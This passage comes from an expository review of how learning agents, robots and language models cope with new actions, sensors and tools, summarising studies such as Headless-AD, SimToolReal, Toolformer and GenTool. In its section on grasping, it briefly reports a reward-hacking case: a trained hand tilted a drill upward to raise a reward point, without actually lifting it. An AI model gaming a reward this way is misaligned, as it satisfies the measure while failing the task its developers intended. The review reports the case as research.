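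Jain and colleagues also ran a harder test with whole classes of unseen tools. The agent trained on ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, and then had to use triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels. The gap between training and test performance grew, though the agent still had what they call reasonable success on the three puzzles they tried. In further tests, performance fell gradually as the unseen tools became less like the training tools. This fits the theory, in which the possible loss grows with the distance to the nearest familiar action. The agent typically failed by placing a tool badly or getting the direction of a conveyor belt wrong.

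To find out how much practice this saves, Jain and colleagues trained other agents directly on one set of new tools in the puzzle with the blue and red balls. Agents that started from scratch needed about 3 million steps to match the original agent's zero-shot performance. An ordinary agent that had learned the puzzle with the old tools, and was given a new output layer for the new ones, needed over 1 million steps. The original agent improved quickly when it trained further on the new tools.

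These figures count only practice on the puzzle, not the 1,024 test shots needed beforehand for each new tool. In a simulator, those shots take almost no effort. On a real robot, someone would have to set up and run them. Jain and colleagues leave getting robots to gather such recordings themselves for future work.

The recordings also depend on human judgement. The researchers used a test ball because the puzzles are about moving balls. For another task, in which the agent stacks blocks into a tower, they used 1,024 pictures of each block from different viewpoints. Pictures show a block's shape but not how slippery it is, so they would prepare an agent badly for stacking slippery blocks. In these experiments, zero-shot use means that the agent has not practised with the tool but has received a good deal of information about it, of a kind that people chose to suit the task.

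### Practising with each new batch of actions

LAICA, the algorithm of Chandak and colleagues, does without recordings and learns about new actions by trying them. Chandak and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks. In a maze, the agent had 256 moves of different lengths and directions. On a tutorial website, it recommended videos from a collection of 1,498. In a multimedia editing program, it recommended the next of 1,843 software tools to the user. (The agent in this last task suggests tools but never operates them, and the user is a statistical model built from logs of real clicks.)

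For each task, the researchers divided the actions at random into five equal batches. The agent began with one batch and received the others one at a time. They compared LAICA with an agent that restarted learning from scratch after every change, and with one that kept its policy and gained extra outputs for the new actions. The better of LAICA's two versions performed almost twice as well as either of these agents on all three tasks. The agent with extra outputs kept its old skill but was slow to benefit from the new actions, and in the maze it failed completely on some trials.

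Only part of this lead comes from handling new actions well. LAICA was already ahead before the second batch of actions arrived, because knowing which actions are alike also speeds up learning with a fixed set. A fairer measure of adaptation would be how much each agent improved after each change from its own level just before the change.

The random division also made the test easier. Each batch was a sample from the same pool, so the maze agent could probably travel in most directions with its first 51 or so moves, and later batches filled the gaps. The experiments did not include the unrelated actions that Chandak and colleagues expect to cause trouble, such as tutorials on entirely new topics. A harder test would have been to add cooking tutorials for an agent that had recommended only software tutorials.

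### Learning what an action does from context

LAICA has to retrain part of its network whenever new actions are added. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent called Headless-AD whose weights stay fixed. It learns about new actions only from the record of its own attempts, which it receives as input.

Headless-AD extends Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a transformer (the type of network used in language models) on the learning histories of other agents. Each history begins with poor attempts and ends with good ones. By learning to predict the next action in these histories, the transformer also learns to imitate the improvement, so its choices on a new task get better as its own attempts accumulate in its input.

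Algorithm Distillation has one output per action, so it cannot use a larger action set without retraining. Even with the same number of actions, each output keeps the meaning it had in training. When Sinii and colleagues shuffled the actions, performance fell, and training on shuffled actions did not solve the problem.

Headless-AD therefore has no output layer (the "head" of the name). It works in four steps:

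1. Each available action gets a random vector. The vectors change at every training step, so the network cannot memorise what a vector stands for.
2. The network receives a list of all these vectors, followed by the history of observations, actions and rewards.
3. It outputs a vector of its own.
4. The software compares this output with each action's vector and uses a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities, or simply picks the closest action.

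The agent can infer what an action does only from what happened after it used that action. For example, if the agent moved left each time a certain vector appeared in its history, that vector stands for moving left.

Sinii and colleagues first tested their agent, Headless-AD, on simulated slot machines whose arms pay out with different, unknown probabilities. It trained on machines with 4 to 20 arms and was then tested on machines with up to 50. They scaled the results so that random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling, a standard method for this problem, scores 1. Headless-AD scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Without the list of available actions at the start of its input, it scored 0.91 with 20 arms and 0.55 with 50.

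In a second task, Darkroom, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal cell, and each action is a sequence of three moves. The agent trained with 50 of these sequences. Its tests included one with 75 unseen sequences and one with all 125, and its success rate averaged 87 per cent across the action sets. On the two larger sets, it did better than versions of Algorithm Distillation that Sinii and colleagues had retrained specifically for those sets.

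The paper calls the approach zero-shot because no weights change. But the agent improves through practice, so this is adaptation in the stricter sense. In Darkroom, it tried 57 different actions on average. The action set stayed the same throughout each test, so these results do not show what happens when a new action is added halfway through a task.

The design limits how many actions the agent can handle. Sinii and colleagues make the random vectors perpendicular to one another, so that moving the output towards one action does not also favour another. A space with n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular vectors. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a third action's vector cannot be perpendicular to both and might be (0.71, 0.71). If the network outputs (1, 0) to select the first action, the similarities are 1, 0 and 0.71, and the softmax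 gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.35. The third action gets twice the probability of the second only because its vector is closer to the output. Using vectors with more dimensions raises the limit, but developers have to choose the number of dimensions before training.

Learning from attempts is also risky. Sinii and colleagues warn that their agent might carry out harmful actions before it learns that they are harmful, and that it may take longer to understand an action very different from those in its training. LAICA's random trials could also include harmful actions. The test shots in CREATE avoid this risk because they happen away from the task.

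### Sensor readings in any order

An ordinary neural network gives each input a fixed role. If the third input carries a wheel's speed during training, the network treats any later signal there as that speed, so swapping two inputs can ruin the policy. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) introduces an agent whose inputs have no fixed roles.

Every input passes through an identical copy of one small network. Each copy sees only its own input and the agent's last action. In the tasks without images, it also has a memory of recent values. From these it computes how much weight the input should get, and the agent adds up the weighted inputs. In simplified form,

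m = Σᵢ σ(q · k(oᵢ, a)) v(oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the i-th input, a is the last action, k is the small network's summary of the input, v(oᵢ) is what the input contributes, q is a fixed vector and σ keeps the weight within limits. The agent computes several such sums with different vectors q, and the rest of the policy receives only the sums. Since the order of the terms does not affect a sum, shuffling the inputs makes no difference to the policy.

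The small network has to recognise an input by its behaviour, and the last action helps with this. For example, the joint angles of a robot's legs all have similar ranges and change in similar ways, but only one responds when the robot moves its left front knee.

Tang and Ha tested the agent on a simulated task with five inputs, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes.

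| Inputs during the test | Ordinary network | Tang and Ha's agent, trained on 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 inputs in their usual order | 593 | 472 |
| The 5 inputs, shuffled | 38 | 471 |
| The 5 inputs and a copy of each | 593 (trained on 10 inputs) | 471 |
| The 5 inputs and 5 channels of noise | 137 (trained on 10 inputs) | 461 |

The flexible agent scores lower in ordinary conditions because it uses the start of each episode to identify its inputs, but shuffling those inputs doesn't lower its score.

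The result with copied inputs is less impressive than it looks. Copying every input doubles each sum, but Tang and Ha multiplied the sums by 0.5 in the tests with extra inputs, so the policy received almost exactly what it received with five inputs. The noise channels are a better test, because the agent has to give them little influence and the correction also halves the contribution of the real inputs. The agent's score barely changed in that test. However, someone had to know that the number of inputs had doubled to apply the correction, and an agent that gained a sensor without warning would not have had this help.

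The agent also needs time to recognise its inputs. When Tang and Ha reshuffled them every 25 steps, the score on the pole task fell from 472 to 107. In the video game Pong it fell from 21, the highest possible, to −20. The score for a simulated four-legged robot fell much less, from 2,576 to 2,053.

Another test in Pong comes closer to adding a sensor. Tang and Ha divided the screen into 196 patches, treated each patch as an input and trained an agent with 80 per cent of them missing. The agent rarely won under these conditions, but when given the whole screen without further training, it achieved what they call a fair result. It could therefore use more information than it had ever received at once. But the researchers removed patches at random during training, so the agent had probably practised with patches from every part of the screen. The extra patches were more of a familiar kind of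 input, like a second identical camera.

The flexibility applies only to inputs. Tang and Ha say that an agent with interchangeable outputs would need feedback from the environment, including reward, to learn what each output does. Headless-AD gets this feedback from the history in its input. Later work on Tang and Ha's design has focused on faster training. Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (*Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, 2025) changed the formula for the weights and reached about the same performance with less training.

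### Missing sensors and damaged hardware

Losing a sensor removes information, whereas receiving readings in the wrong order does not. A policy may also treat the failed sensor's input as a real measurement. If a laser rangefinder fails and its inputs show the maximum distance, for example, the policy may act as if the way ahead is clear.

*DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) simulates teams of four robots that share one policy, trained with a laser rangefinder, a colour camera and a depth camera on every robot. In the most severe test, one robot has only the laser, one only the colour camera and one only the depth camera, while the fourth has all three but with a weaker laser. The method keeps the policy fixed and places a small network between each robot's sensors and the policy. At first this network passes the readings on unchanged. The software then tries eight random changes to the network, tests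 each in a short run from the same starting point, and keeps the best one if the team earns more reward than it did without the change.

Trial runs take up about three quarters or more of the total allowance of 200,000 steps. Each run lasts 125 steps, and each of the four robots needs nine runs per round (one without changes and eight with), so a round takes 4 × 9 × 125 = 4,500 steps. A round follows every three episodes of normal work, which last up to 500 steps each, or at most 1,500 steps in total.

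The results were mixed. DC-Ada helped most in a mapping task with severe sensor differences, where teams more often explored the target 75 per cent of the area. Yet the frozen policy with no adaptation earned the most reward in mapping, and rescaling the readings to a standard average and spread earned the most in a warehouse task. DC-Ada selects its changes by reward, so it is somewhat surprising that it improved completion more clearly than reward. The short runs may partly explain this, since Alqithami notes that an improvement over the first quarter of an episode may not last to the end.

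DC-Ada cannot accept a new kind of sensor as it stands. Its policy always receives the same list of numbers: 16 for the laser, 32 for the colour camera and 16 for the depth camera. Constants replace the readings of missing sensors. In the severe test, one robot has a better laser than the robots had in training, with a longer range and 32 rays instead of 16, but the simulator compresses the 32 rays into the usual 16 numbers before the policy receives them.

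A robot on another planet might not be able to use DC-Ada, because it often can't measure its reward without the exact object positions that a simulator provides. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tried to have robots adapt to damage without any reward after training.

Orsula and colleagues use an agent with a world model, a set of networks that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts the next state and the reward. The policy trains on sequences that the model generates. After a fault, they freeze the parts that encode observations and predict reward, and update only the part that predicts the next state. For example, if a rover's front right wheel jams, the rover turns right when it tries to drive straight. The updated model predicts the turn, and the policy can learn to steer against it using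 the old reward predictor.

The simulation experiments used a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft that had lost three of its 12 thrusters and a robot arm whose screwdriver mount was bent by 15 degrees. Agents had 60 minutes to adapt, with three runs per task. The unadapted policies failed badly. The adapting agents recovered quickly at first, though less fully than agents that received the true reward. Performance then became unstable and declined, particularly for the spacecraft and the screwdriver.

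Orsula and colleagues think that continued updates gradually change what the internal states represent, so that the frozen reward predictor no longer fits them. If they are right, the predicted reward, which is a proxy, becomes less accurate while the agent continues to train on it. The proxy in the cleaning-log example also became misleading, but because of a new tool rather than a change in the proxy itself. An operator could limit the damage by stopping the updates early, but it would be hard to know when without a measure of the true reward.

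The three robots kept the same action sets, but some of the actions no longer had any effect. None of the robots gained a sensor or an actuator.

### Adding a new kind of sensor

The sensors added in these experiments therefore supplied only copies of existing inputs, noise, or extra patches of a familiar screen. No agent gained a new kind of measurement after training and had to work out what it was useful for.

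The kitchen robot with a new thermometer shows why this would be harder. An agent with Tang and Ha's design could accept the temperature as an extra input, but its small network was not trained on temperatures and might process the reading as a slowly changing position. Even if the network identified the reading correctly, the rest of the policy would have no learned response to it, because nothing in the robot's training connected a high reading with waiting for the stove to cool.

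Good's theorem offers little reassurance here, because a real agent does not start out knowing how the readings relate to the world and has to learn this from reward, examples or a description. DC-Ada learns from reward, and an engineer could presumably extend its small network to accept thermometer readings, but Alqithami did not try this.

A direct test would not be difficult to set up in a simulator. Researchers could train an agent with only a camera, add a thermometer, and measure how much practice it needs before it burns fewer cloths. Giving a second agent a channel of noise instead of the thermometer would show whether the benefit came from the temperature readings or from the extra practice.

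## Robots that pick up unfamiliar tools

A robot that picks up a real hammer has to deal with physics that the agent in the CREATE puzzles could ignore, because that agent only placed tools on a screen. The hammer extends the robot's reach, putting the striking face perhaps 25 centimetres from the fingers, but it also adds weight. A 300-gram head at that distance twists the wrist with a torque of 0.3 × 9.8 × 0.25, or about 0.74 newton-metres, and each blow adds a much larger jolt. The grip may also slip. If a 50-centimetre stick turns by 10 degrees in the hand, its tip moves by almost 9 centimetres, even though the robot's joint angles stay the same.

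The hand's movement may not resemble the tool's. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* describes an experiment in which macaques learned to use ordinary pliers and reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. The paper calls it "distalization" when the place an animal has to control moves from its hand to the tool.

### The body schema

Many roboticists who work on this problem borrow the idea of the body schema from neuroscience. The body schema is the brain's working model of the body's shape and position, which it uses to control movement. The best-known evidence that this model can include a tool comes from Atsushi Iriki's experiments with macaques, summarised in *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* (Iriki and Taoka, 2012).

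Japanese macaques don't normally use tools in the wild, but after two weeks of intensive training they could pull in distant food with a rake. Researchers recorded neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex that respond both to touch on the hand and to objects seen near the hand. After the monkeys had used the rake, these neurons also responded to objects seen along its length. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, this added response faded when the monkeys went back to using their hands. Hiruma, Ito and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Active Visual Attention for Real-time Robot Motion Generation* that merely holding the rake did not produce it.

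Iriki and his colleagues concluded that the rake had become part of the monkey's body schema. The recordings show only where a visible object makes certain neurons fire, so *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* calls them indirect evidence. *Against cortical reorganisation* treats the idea that tools are incorporated into the body schema as a popular view that needs examining. It reserves the word "reorganisation" for cases where a brain area takes on a qualitatively new function, and a longer receptive field may not meet that definition. Iriki and Taoka suggest that these neurons are flexible because arms grow, in which case the rake amounts to a sudden lengthening of the arm and the neurons keep their old function. In the pliers experiment, some neurons in the motor cortex followed the closing of the pliers and others followed the movements of the hand, so the monkey's brain evidently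 still kept track of the hand.

The training may also have changed the brain's structure. In a study of three animals, grey matter increased by up to 23 per cent according to Iriki and Taoka, but by up to 17 per cent according to *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates*.

Whichever side is right about monkeys, a robot controller that treats the tool's tip as the end of the arm can reuse much of the information it already has about the arm. Hiruma and colleagues trained a robot by imitation to pick up a spray bottle, and to drag it closer with a squeegee first if it was too far away. Their network selects a few points in the camera image to follow. It followed the gripper when the robot was picking up the bottle and the squeegee when the robot was dragging the bottle, as if each were the end of the arm. With the objects in new positions, the robot completed the whole sequence in 26 of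 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the better of two existing designs.

### Correcting for a grip that shifts

Earlier robots learned about a new tool by moving it and measuring what happened. Some swung the tool and estimated its weight and balance from the forces at the wrist, while others made exploratory movements before starting work. Hiruma and colleagues argue that these methods are too slow when a robot must switch tools mid-task.

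Kawaharazuka, Okada and Inaba (2024), in *Adaptive Robotic Tool-Tip Control Learning Considering Online Changes in Grasping State*, update the estimate during the work itself. Their network computes

x = h(u, p)

where x is the position of the tool's tip, u is the set of joint angles that the robot commands, and p is a short list of numbers that stands for the grip. In training, the robot holds the tool in several ways and records where the tip goes. Each grip k has its own pₖ, which starts at zero, and training adjusts all the pₖ together with the network's weights. Nobody has to measure or label the grips. In simulation, where p had two numbers, the learned values lined up neatly by the length and angle at which the robot held the tool.

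The weights stay fixed while the robot works. A camera locates the tip, and the software compares the measured position with the predicted one. After ten measurements, the software starts adjusting p to reduce the error. To move the tip to a target, it searches for joint angles whose predicted tip position is close to the target.

Adjusting only p gives a correction that carries over to a new arm posture better than retraining the network's weights does. When the grip changed in simulation, the tip was initially about 240 millimetres off target. Adjusting p reduced the error to 31.5 millimetres, while retraining the weights reduced it to 19.2. But when the robot then followed the same path with its arm in a different posture, the error was 22.6 millimetres with the adjusted p and 207 with the retrained weights, because retraining had fitted the network to the few postures in its latest training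 data.

Kawaharazuka and colleagues also tested two physical robots with a duster, whose cloth hangs from the end of a stick. For a harder test, they attached a second stick with a flexible joint. During each test, someone pushed on the tool to shift it in the robot's hand. The table gives approximate errors in millimetres.

| Robot and tool | At first | After adaptation | After the push | After adapting again |
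|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 robot, ordinary duster | 350 | 100 | little change | little change |
| PR2 robot, jointed duster | 890 | 160 | 450 | 190 |
| Musculoskeletal arm, ordinary duster | 260 | 120 | large increase | 180 |

An error of 10 centimetres is acceptable for dusting a shelf but not for drilling. Kawaharazuka and colleagues attribute part of this error to the cloth, which has no fixed shape for the camera to locate. The robot also needs training data for every tool, which is a more basic limit. These experiments tested an unfamiliar grip on a familiar duster. The researchers think p could also represent the type of tool, but they expect this to work only for tools whose properties lie between those of the tools in the training data.

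### Judging a tool by its shape

A robot could avoid some of this practice if it could tell what a tool is good for by looking at it. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular body. For example, a rake affords pulling to a robot that can hold it.

*Learning at the Ends* (Saponaro, Vicente and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot can use experience with its own hand to work out what a tool can do. The iCub, a child-sized humanoid, tapped a toy brick and a pear from the left and the right, pushed them away and drew them closer, with its fingers straight, bent or arched. A probabilistic model learned to use the action and the outlines of the hand and the object to predict how far the object would move. The researchers then gave the model the outlines of a stick, a rake and a hook, and compared its predictions with existing records of the iCub using those tools.

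The researchers divided the possible movements into five ranges along each of two axes, giving 25 outcomes. The model picked the right outcome 72 per cent of the time for hands and 53 per cent of the time for tools it had no experience with. A model trained on the tools was right 58 per cent of the time, so experience with the hand was almost as useful as experience with the tools.

The 4 per cent expected from random guessing is a weak comparison, because a model that took no account of the tool's shape could also beat it easily. An object tapped from the right usually moves left whatever touches it. Shape matters mainly for pulling an object closer, where a straight stick is nearly useless. For this action, the model trained on hands accepted the rake in every view and the hook in 62 per cent of views, but also the stick in 54 per cent. The model trained on tools rejected the stick far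 more often, but also rejected the rake in about half the views. For the other three actions, both models accepted every tool every time.

In *Learning Generalizable Tool Use with Non-rigid Grasp-pose Registration*, Mosbach and Behnke (2023) use a tool's shape to decide how a robot hand should hold it. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrates one grasp for each category of tool (drills, hammers and mugs). Software then bends a model of the demonstrated tool to match another tool of the same kind, moving the finger positions with it. This takes about three seconds and can be done from a partial view. The robot hand then learns to use ten tools per category through reinforcement learning in simulation, and three others are kept for the test.

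The training produced a small case of reward hacking. Mosbach and Behnke found that when the lifting reward depended on the height of a fixed point that happened to be at the drill's tip, the agent learned to tilt the drill up without lifting it. They then based the reward on the height of the tool's lowest point.

### One policy for many tools

In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) train a single policy on many different invented tools, hoping that real tools will fall within the same range. Each invented tool is a handle with a head at one end. Each part is a simple block or rounded cylinder. The handle is 5 to 30 centimetres long, and the head can be much denser than the handle, as in a hammer.

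The robot has a five-fingered hand with 22 joints on an arm with 7. In simulation it has to pick up a tool and move it to a series of random positions and orientations, or goals. The distance d to a goal is the largest gap between any of four points on the tool and the place where that point should be. Once the robot has lifted the tool, the main part of its reward is

r = max(d* − d, 0) + B · 1[d < ε]

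where d* is the smallest distance so far and B is a bonus for coming within a tolerance ε. If the closest approach was 8 centimetres and the tool moves to 6, the robot earns a reward for 2 centimetres of progress. Moving back to 8 and then to 6 again earns nothing, and neither does hovering near the goal.

The policy receives the tool's position and orientation and a rough box around the handle, but not the tool's full shape or weight. The policy has a memory, so it can in principle infer such properties as it handles the tool. Random pushes, noise and delays during training prepare the policy for the real world.

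A person sets a real task by performing it with the tool in front of a depth camera. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the tool, and a user marks the handle and the head with a few clicks. The software also turns the person's movement into a path of about three goals per second. The robot follows the goals in order, moving to the next when it comes within 2 centimetres of the current one.

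Kedia and colleagues tested the robot on 12 real tools in 6 categories. Each tool had two paths, and the robot tried each of the 24 paths five times. Each trial's score is the percentage of goals reached, so a robot that drops its brush after reaching 30 of 40 goals scores 75%. The results below combine the scores from individual trials.

| Tools | Average score (%) | Complete paths, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
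| Erasers | 100 | 20 |
| Hammers | 89 | 13 |
| Markers | 79 | 14 |
| Spatulas | 76 | 9 |
| Brushes | 74 | 10 |
| Screwdrivers | 58 | 4 |

The robot completed an average of 79 per cent of the path over all 120 trials, but it completed the whole path in only 70 of them. Erasers were easy because the hand doesn't have to turn them, and screwdrivers were hardest because the fingers have to keep spinning them. Thin or heavy tools also caused trouble. The robot did better with a claw hammer than with a 331-gram mallet, but the claw hammer was 3D-printed and weighed 36 grams, less than a tenth of the weight of a carpenter's hammer.

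The most common cause of failure was the camera software losing track of the tool, often because the hand hid it. This accounted for 43.7 per cent of failures. The robot dropped the tool in 34.5 per cent, failed to turn it far enough in 18.2 per cent and failed to grasp it in 3.6 per cent.

These scores measure how far the tool followed a set path, not whether it did the job, as Kedia and colleagues acknowledge. The screwdrivers turned in the air, with no screw. A hammer could score 100 per cent without driving the nail, since the tolerance of 2 centimetres is wider than most nail heads. The policy also does not account for its surroundings, so it may hit obstacles, and it cannot change the path if something goes wrong.

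Kedia and colleagues report a 37 per cent advantage over two other methods, but this comparison was narrower than the main test. It used one red brush in two starting positions, with five trials each. The method that copied the person's hand movements never picked up the brush. The method that kept a fixed grip worked when the brush started upright, but when the brush started on its side, the arm hit the table.

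In simulation, the policy performed as well as specialists that had each trained on one tool and one path, although it had never practised with those tools or paths. The specialists did much worse when the tool or the path changed, as their training would suggest. This shows that skill with one brush does not necessarily carry over to another.

This is zero-shot use, but a person had already worked out what each tool was for and shown the movement with the same tool. Like the test shots in CREATE, the video gives the robot information it would otherwise have to discover.

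### Robots that design or improvise tools

*RobotSmith* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs its own tools. One model proposes a tool made of simple parts, and a second checks pictures of it for problems, such as a shape the gripper could not hold. Once the tool passes this check, a planner writes a sequence of grasps and movements. An optimiser then adjusts the tool's dimensions and the robot's movements together. It tests 20 variants in a physics simulator, uses the results to choose the next 20, and continues for 50 rounds, or 1,000 simulated attempts.

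Lin and colleagues ran the system eight times on each of nine simulated tasks, such as lifting a bowl, filling a bottle and flattening dough. It succeeded in 50.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.4 per cent using tools from a general 3D-model generator, 11.1 per cent using tools from an online library and 2.8 per cent using the bare gripper. The generator made a funnel with three pipes, and the library returned a hammer for flattening dough. The gripper's few successes were doubtful, because it often "cut" dough by nearly crushing it until the dough broke into two uneven pieces.

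The language models' first designs and plans were rarely good enough. Without the optimiser, the success rate fell to 5 per cent, and with only the tool's dimensions fixed it was 32 per cent. Much of the system's performance therefore comes from practice in the simulator, so this is adaptation rather than zero-shot use. Lin and colleagues also 3D-printed some of the tools and used them on a real arm, which held a phone, shaped dough and made a sesame pancake, but they give no success rates.

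A robot can also use nearby objects as tools. RoboTool, the system in *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), gives GPT-4 a written description of the scene and has it write the robot's program. In one task, a four-legged robot has to walk from one sofa to another. GPT-4 calculates from the sofas' positions and sizes that the gap is 0.4 metres, while the robot can cross only 0.1 metres. It then plans for the robot to push a nearby surfboard across the gap as a bridge, determines where to push it and writes the code. In other tasks, a robot arm hooks a milk carton with a hammer and joins magnetic blocks into a stick to press a distant button.

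Xu and colleagues report that RoboTool did far better than their baselines on six such tasks, in simulation and on real robots. But RoboTool was given the objects' positions, sizes and properties in words, along with skills that engineers had already built, such as "push to position". Unlike SimToolReal, which had to handle a new object in a prescribed way, GPT-4 had to find a new use for a familiar object.

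Improvisation also makes a list of permitted tools hard to apply, because for RoboTool the list would have to cover everything the robot can push or lift. Restricting the robot's skills would be more practical, for instance by limiting how hard it can push.

### New grippers on general robot policies

A new gripper poses a related problem for general policies, which learn from recordings of many different robots. The same command can move two robots differently, so experience with one does not transfer directly to the other.

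In *SCAR*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to separate what an action does from the command that causes it. One network summarises the change between successive video frames as a vector z, and another uses z to predict the next frames. A third network is trained to predict from z which robot is in the video, while training also changes z to make this prediction harder. Ideally, z then describes an action like "move the cup left" for any arm. A final network learns to translate a particular robot's commands into z.

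Liu and colleagues used 300 recordings from each of three simulated robots and only ten from a fourth. They report that the shared description helped the model adapt to the fourth robot better than raw commands did. The model predicts video but does not choose actions, so the result is only a step towards a policy that works with a new gripper. Predicting a gripper's movements is also easier than controlling its contact with an object, where a small error can make the robot drop it.

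### What counts as an unfamiliar tool

These experiments use "new" and "unseen" for quite different things, so their success rates are not comparable.

| Work | What was new | What the robot had to go on | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaharazuka and colleagues | The grip on a familiar duster | Measurements with the same duster | Error at the tip |
| Saponaro and colleagues | A stick, a rake and a hook | Experience with its hand, and the tools' outlines | Predicted movement of an object |
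| Mosbach and Behnke | Another drill, hammer or mug | Ten similar tools and one demonstrated grasp | Tool in position, or nail driven in |
| Kedia and colleagues | 12 household tools | Invented tools, and a video of each real tool in use | Share of a path followed |
| Lin and colleagues | A tool of the system's own design | 1,000 simulated attempts | Task score above 0.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | A new use for a familiar object | A written description and ready-made skills | Task completed |

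Nearly all the tools in SimToolReal have a rigid handle with a head, like the invented tools in training, although they look varied. Kedia and colleagues say their method may not handle scissors, because a single position and orientation cannot describe two moving blades.

Shape can also mislead, since a soldering iron looks much like a thick marker but has a hot tip. A policy that receives only the tool's position and a box around its handle receives no information about the heat. SimToolReal's robot keeps trying to pick up a tool it has dropped, which is useful with a marker but could be dangerous with a soldering iron.

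## How language models are trained to use tools they have not seen

SimToolReal prepared a robot for real tools by training it on many invented ones. Developers of language models do something similar with software tools, and their models can also read a tool's description before calling it. Further training improves how models use these descriptions. In many published tests, though, the "unseen" tools closely resemble tools from training, and the largest gains often come from requests the model has seen before.

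### Early work (2023)

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. The model produced its own training data. After seeing a few examples for each tool, it inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, and software ran them. A call stayed in the text only if

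L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next words when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is its error without the result, either with or without the call, whichever error is lower. The threshold τ sets how much the result has to help.

For example, suppose a text says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29 per cent, passed a test. GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator and 0.8 after the calculator returns 0.29. If we ignore a weighting that favours the nearest words, the error −log p falls from about 3.0 to 0.2. This drop is larger than the threshold τ = 1, so the call stays in the text. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on text containing the calls that passed this test.

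On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer scored 5.2 to 18.6 points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. But its skill with the five tools was stored in its weights, so adding a sixth would have required new examples, new training text and another round of fine-tuning.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write the code that loads a machine-learning model from one of three public collections, with 1,645 possible calls in total. In one version, each training request came with the documentation for the right call, so the model learned to copy details from it. Patil and colleagues report that this version could follow documentation that changed after training.

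Even without documentation, Gorilla wrote the correct call for 59 per cent of requests involving one collection, Torch Hub, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a call that does not exist 37 per cent of the time, and Gorilla 7 per cent. However, the researchers kept only the test requests out of training, not the tools, so Gorilla had probably trained on most of the calls it was tested on.

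Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, gave language models documentation for tools without further training. On existing tests, documentation alone worked about as well as examples of the tools in use. On a new test with hundreds of tools, it worked significantly better than examples alone. The language models also used documentation for newly released image and video models to work out how to combine them and recreate applications that other developers had recently released.

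Models now routinely read tool descriptions at run time. Qi and colleagues note that MCP replaces the separate connector that each tool used to need. Developers now mostly train models on transcripts of whole tasks and through reinforcement learning, rather than on web text with tool calls inserted. Recent research focuses on how models can choose well among tools and find out how an unfamiliar one behaves.

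### Practising the arrival of a new tool

A model can learn to associate a type of request with one tool so firmly that it ignores a better one. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned to answer questions about New York restaurants with a web search and keeps doing so when a restaurant guide becomes available.

GenTool counters this by training the model on the same request with different sets of tools. Suppose a user asks for the best restaurants in New York and their cuisines. The training examples come in two kinds of pair:

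1. **From no tool to one.** In the first example, no available tool suits the request, and the correct response is to answer directly. In the second, a suitable tool is available, and the correct response is to call it.
2. **From weak to strong.** In the first example, the only useful tool lists restaurants without their cuisines, and the model should call it. In the second, a tool that gives both is also available, and the model should call that one.

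The model first ranks the available tools and then writes a call to the top one. Without the ranking step, tool selection accuracy fell by 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 10.9 points for Mistral 7B.

He et al. started from 800 human-checked requests, each needing one tool. They used GPT-4o to write weaker versions of the tools and new requests to suit them, producing 33,286 examples with 1,633 tools. They used 67 per cent of the groups of related tools and requests for training and built the tests from the rest. Each test offered five similar tools plus the option of answering directly.

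The table shows the percentage of times each of four models selected the right tool. The "one of each pair" models were trained on only one example from each pair, so their training data was smaller and contained fewer contrasts.

| Model | No further training | One of each pair | GenTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.0 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 24.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
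| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5 | 60.5 | 90.2 |

GPT-4o scored 75.9 per cent without further training. The comparison favours the trained models, because they had trained on thousands of examples that used the test's format and its rules about when to answer directly.

The overall scores also combine four quite different conditions. The next table gives GenTool's average lead over the best alternative training method in each.

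| Request | Correct tool | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 34.1 |
| Seen | Unseen | 18.4 |
| Unseen | Seen | 3.2 |
| Unseen | Unseen | 2.8 |

GenTool therefore helps mainly with requests that the model has seen before. Some test requests appeared in training with no suitable tool, so a model that memorised the request would still answer directly when a suitable tool became available. Training on GenTool's pairs teaches the model that the answer depends on which tools are available. GenTool's lead is much smaller on new requests, probably because the model has no memorised answer to overcome.

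Even the "unseen" tools resembled tools used in training. He and colleagues could train a model on a weak version of a tool, then test it on an unseen stronger version with the same format. When they trained models only on examples closely related to the test, Mistral's accuracy fell from 45.3 per cent without further training to 11.6 per cent. They conclude that existing models rely heavily on memorising tools rather than understanding how to use them.

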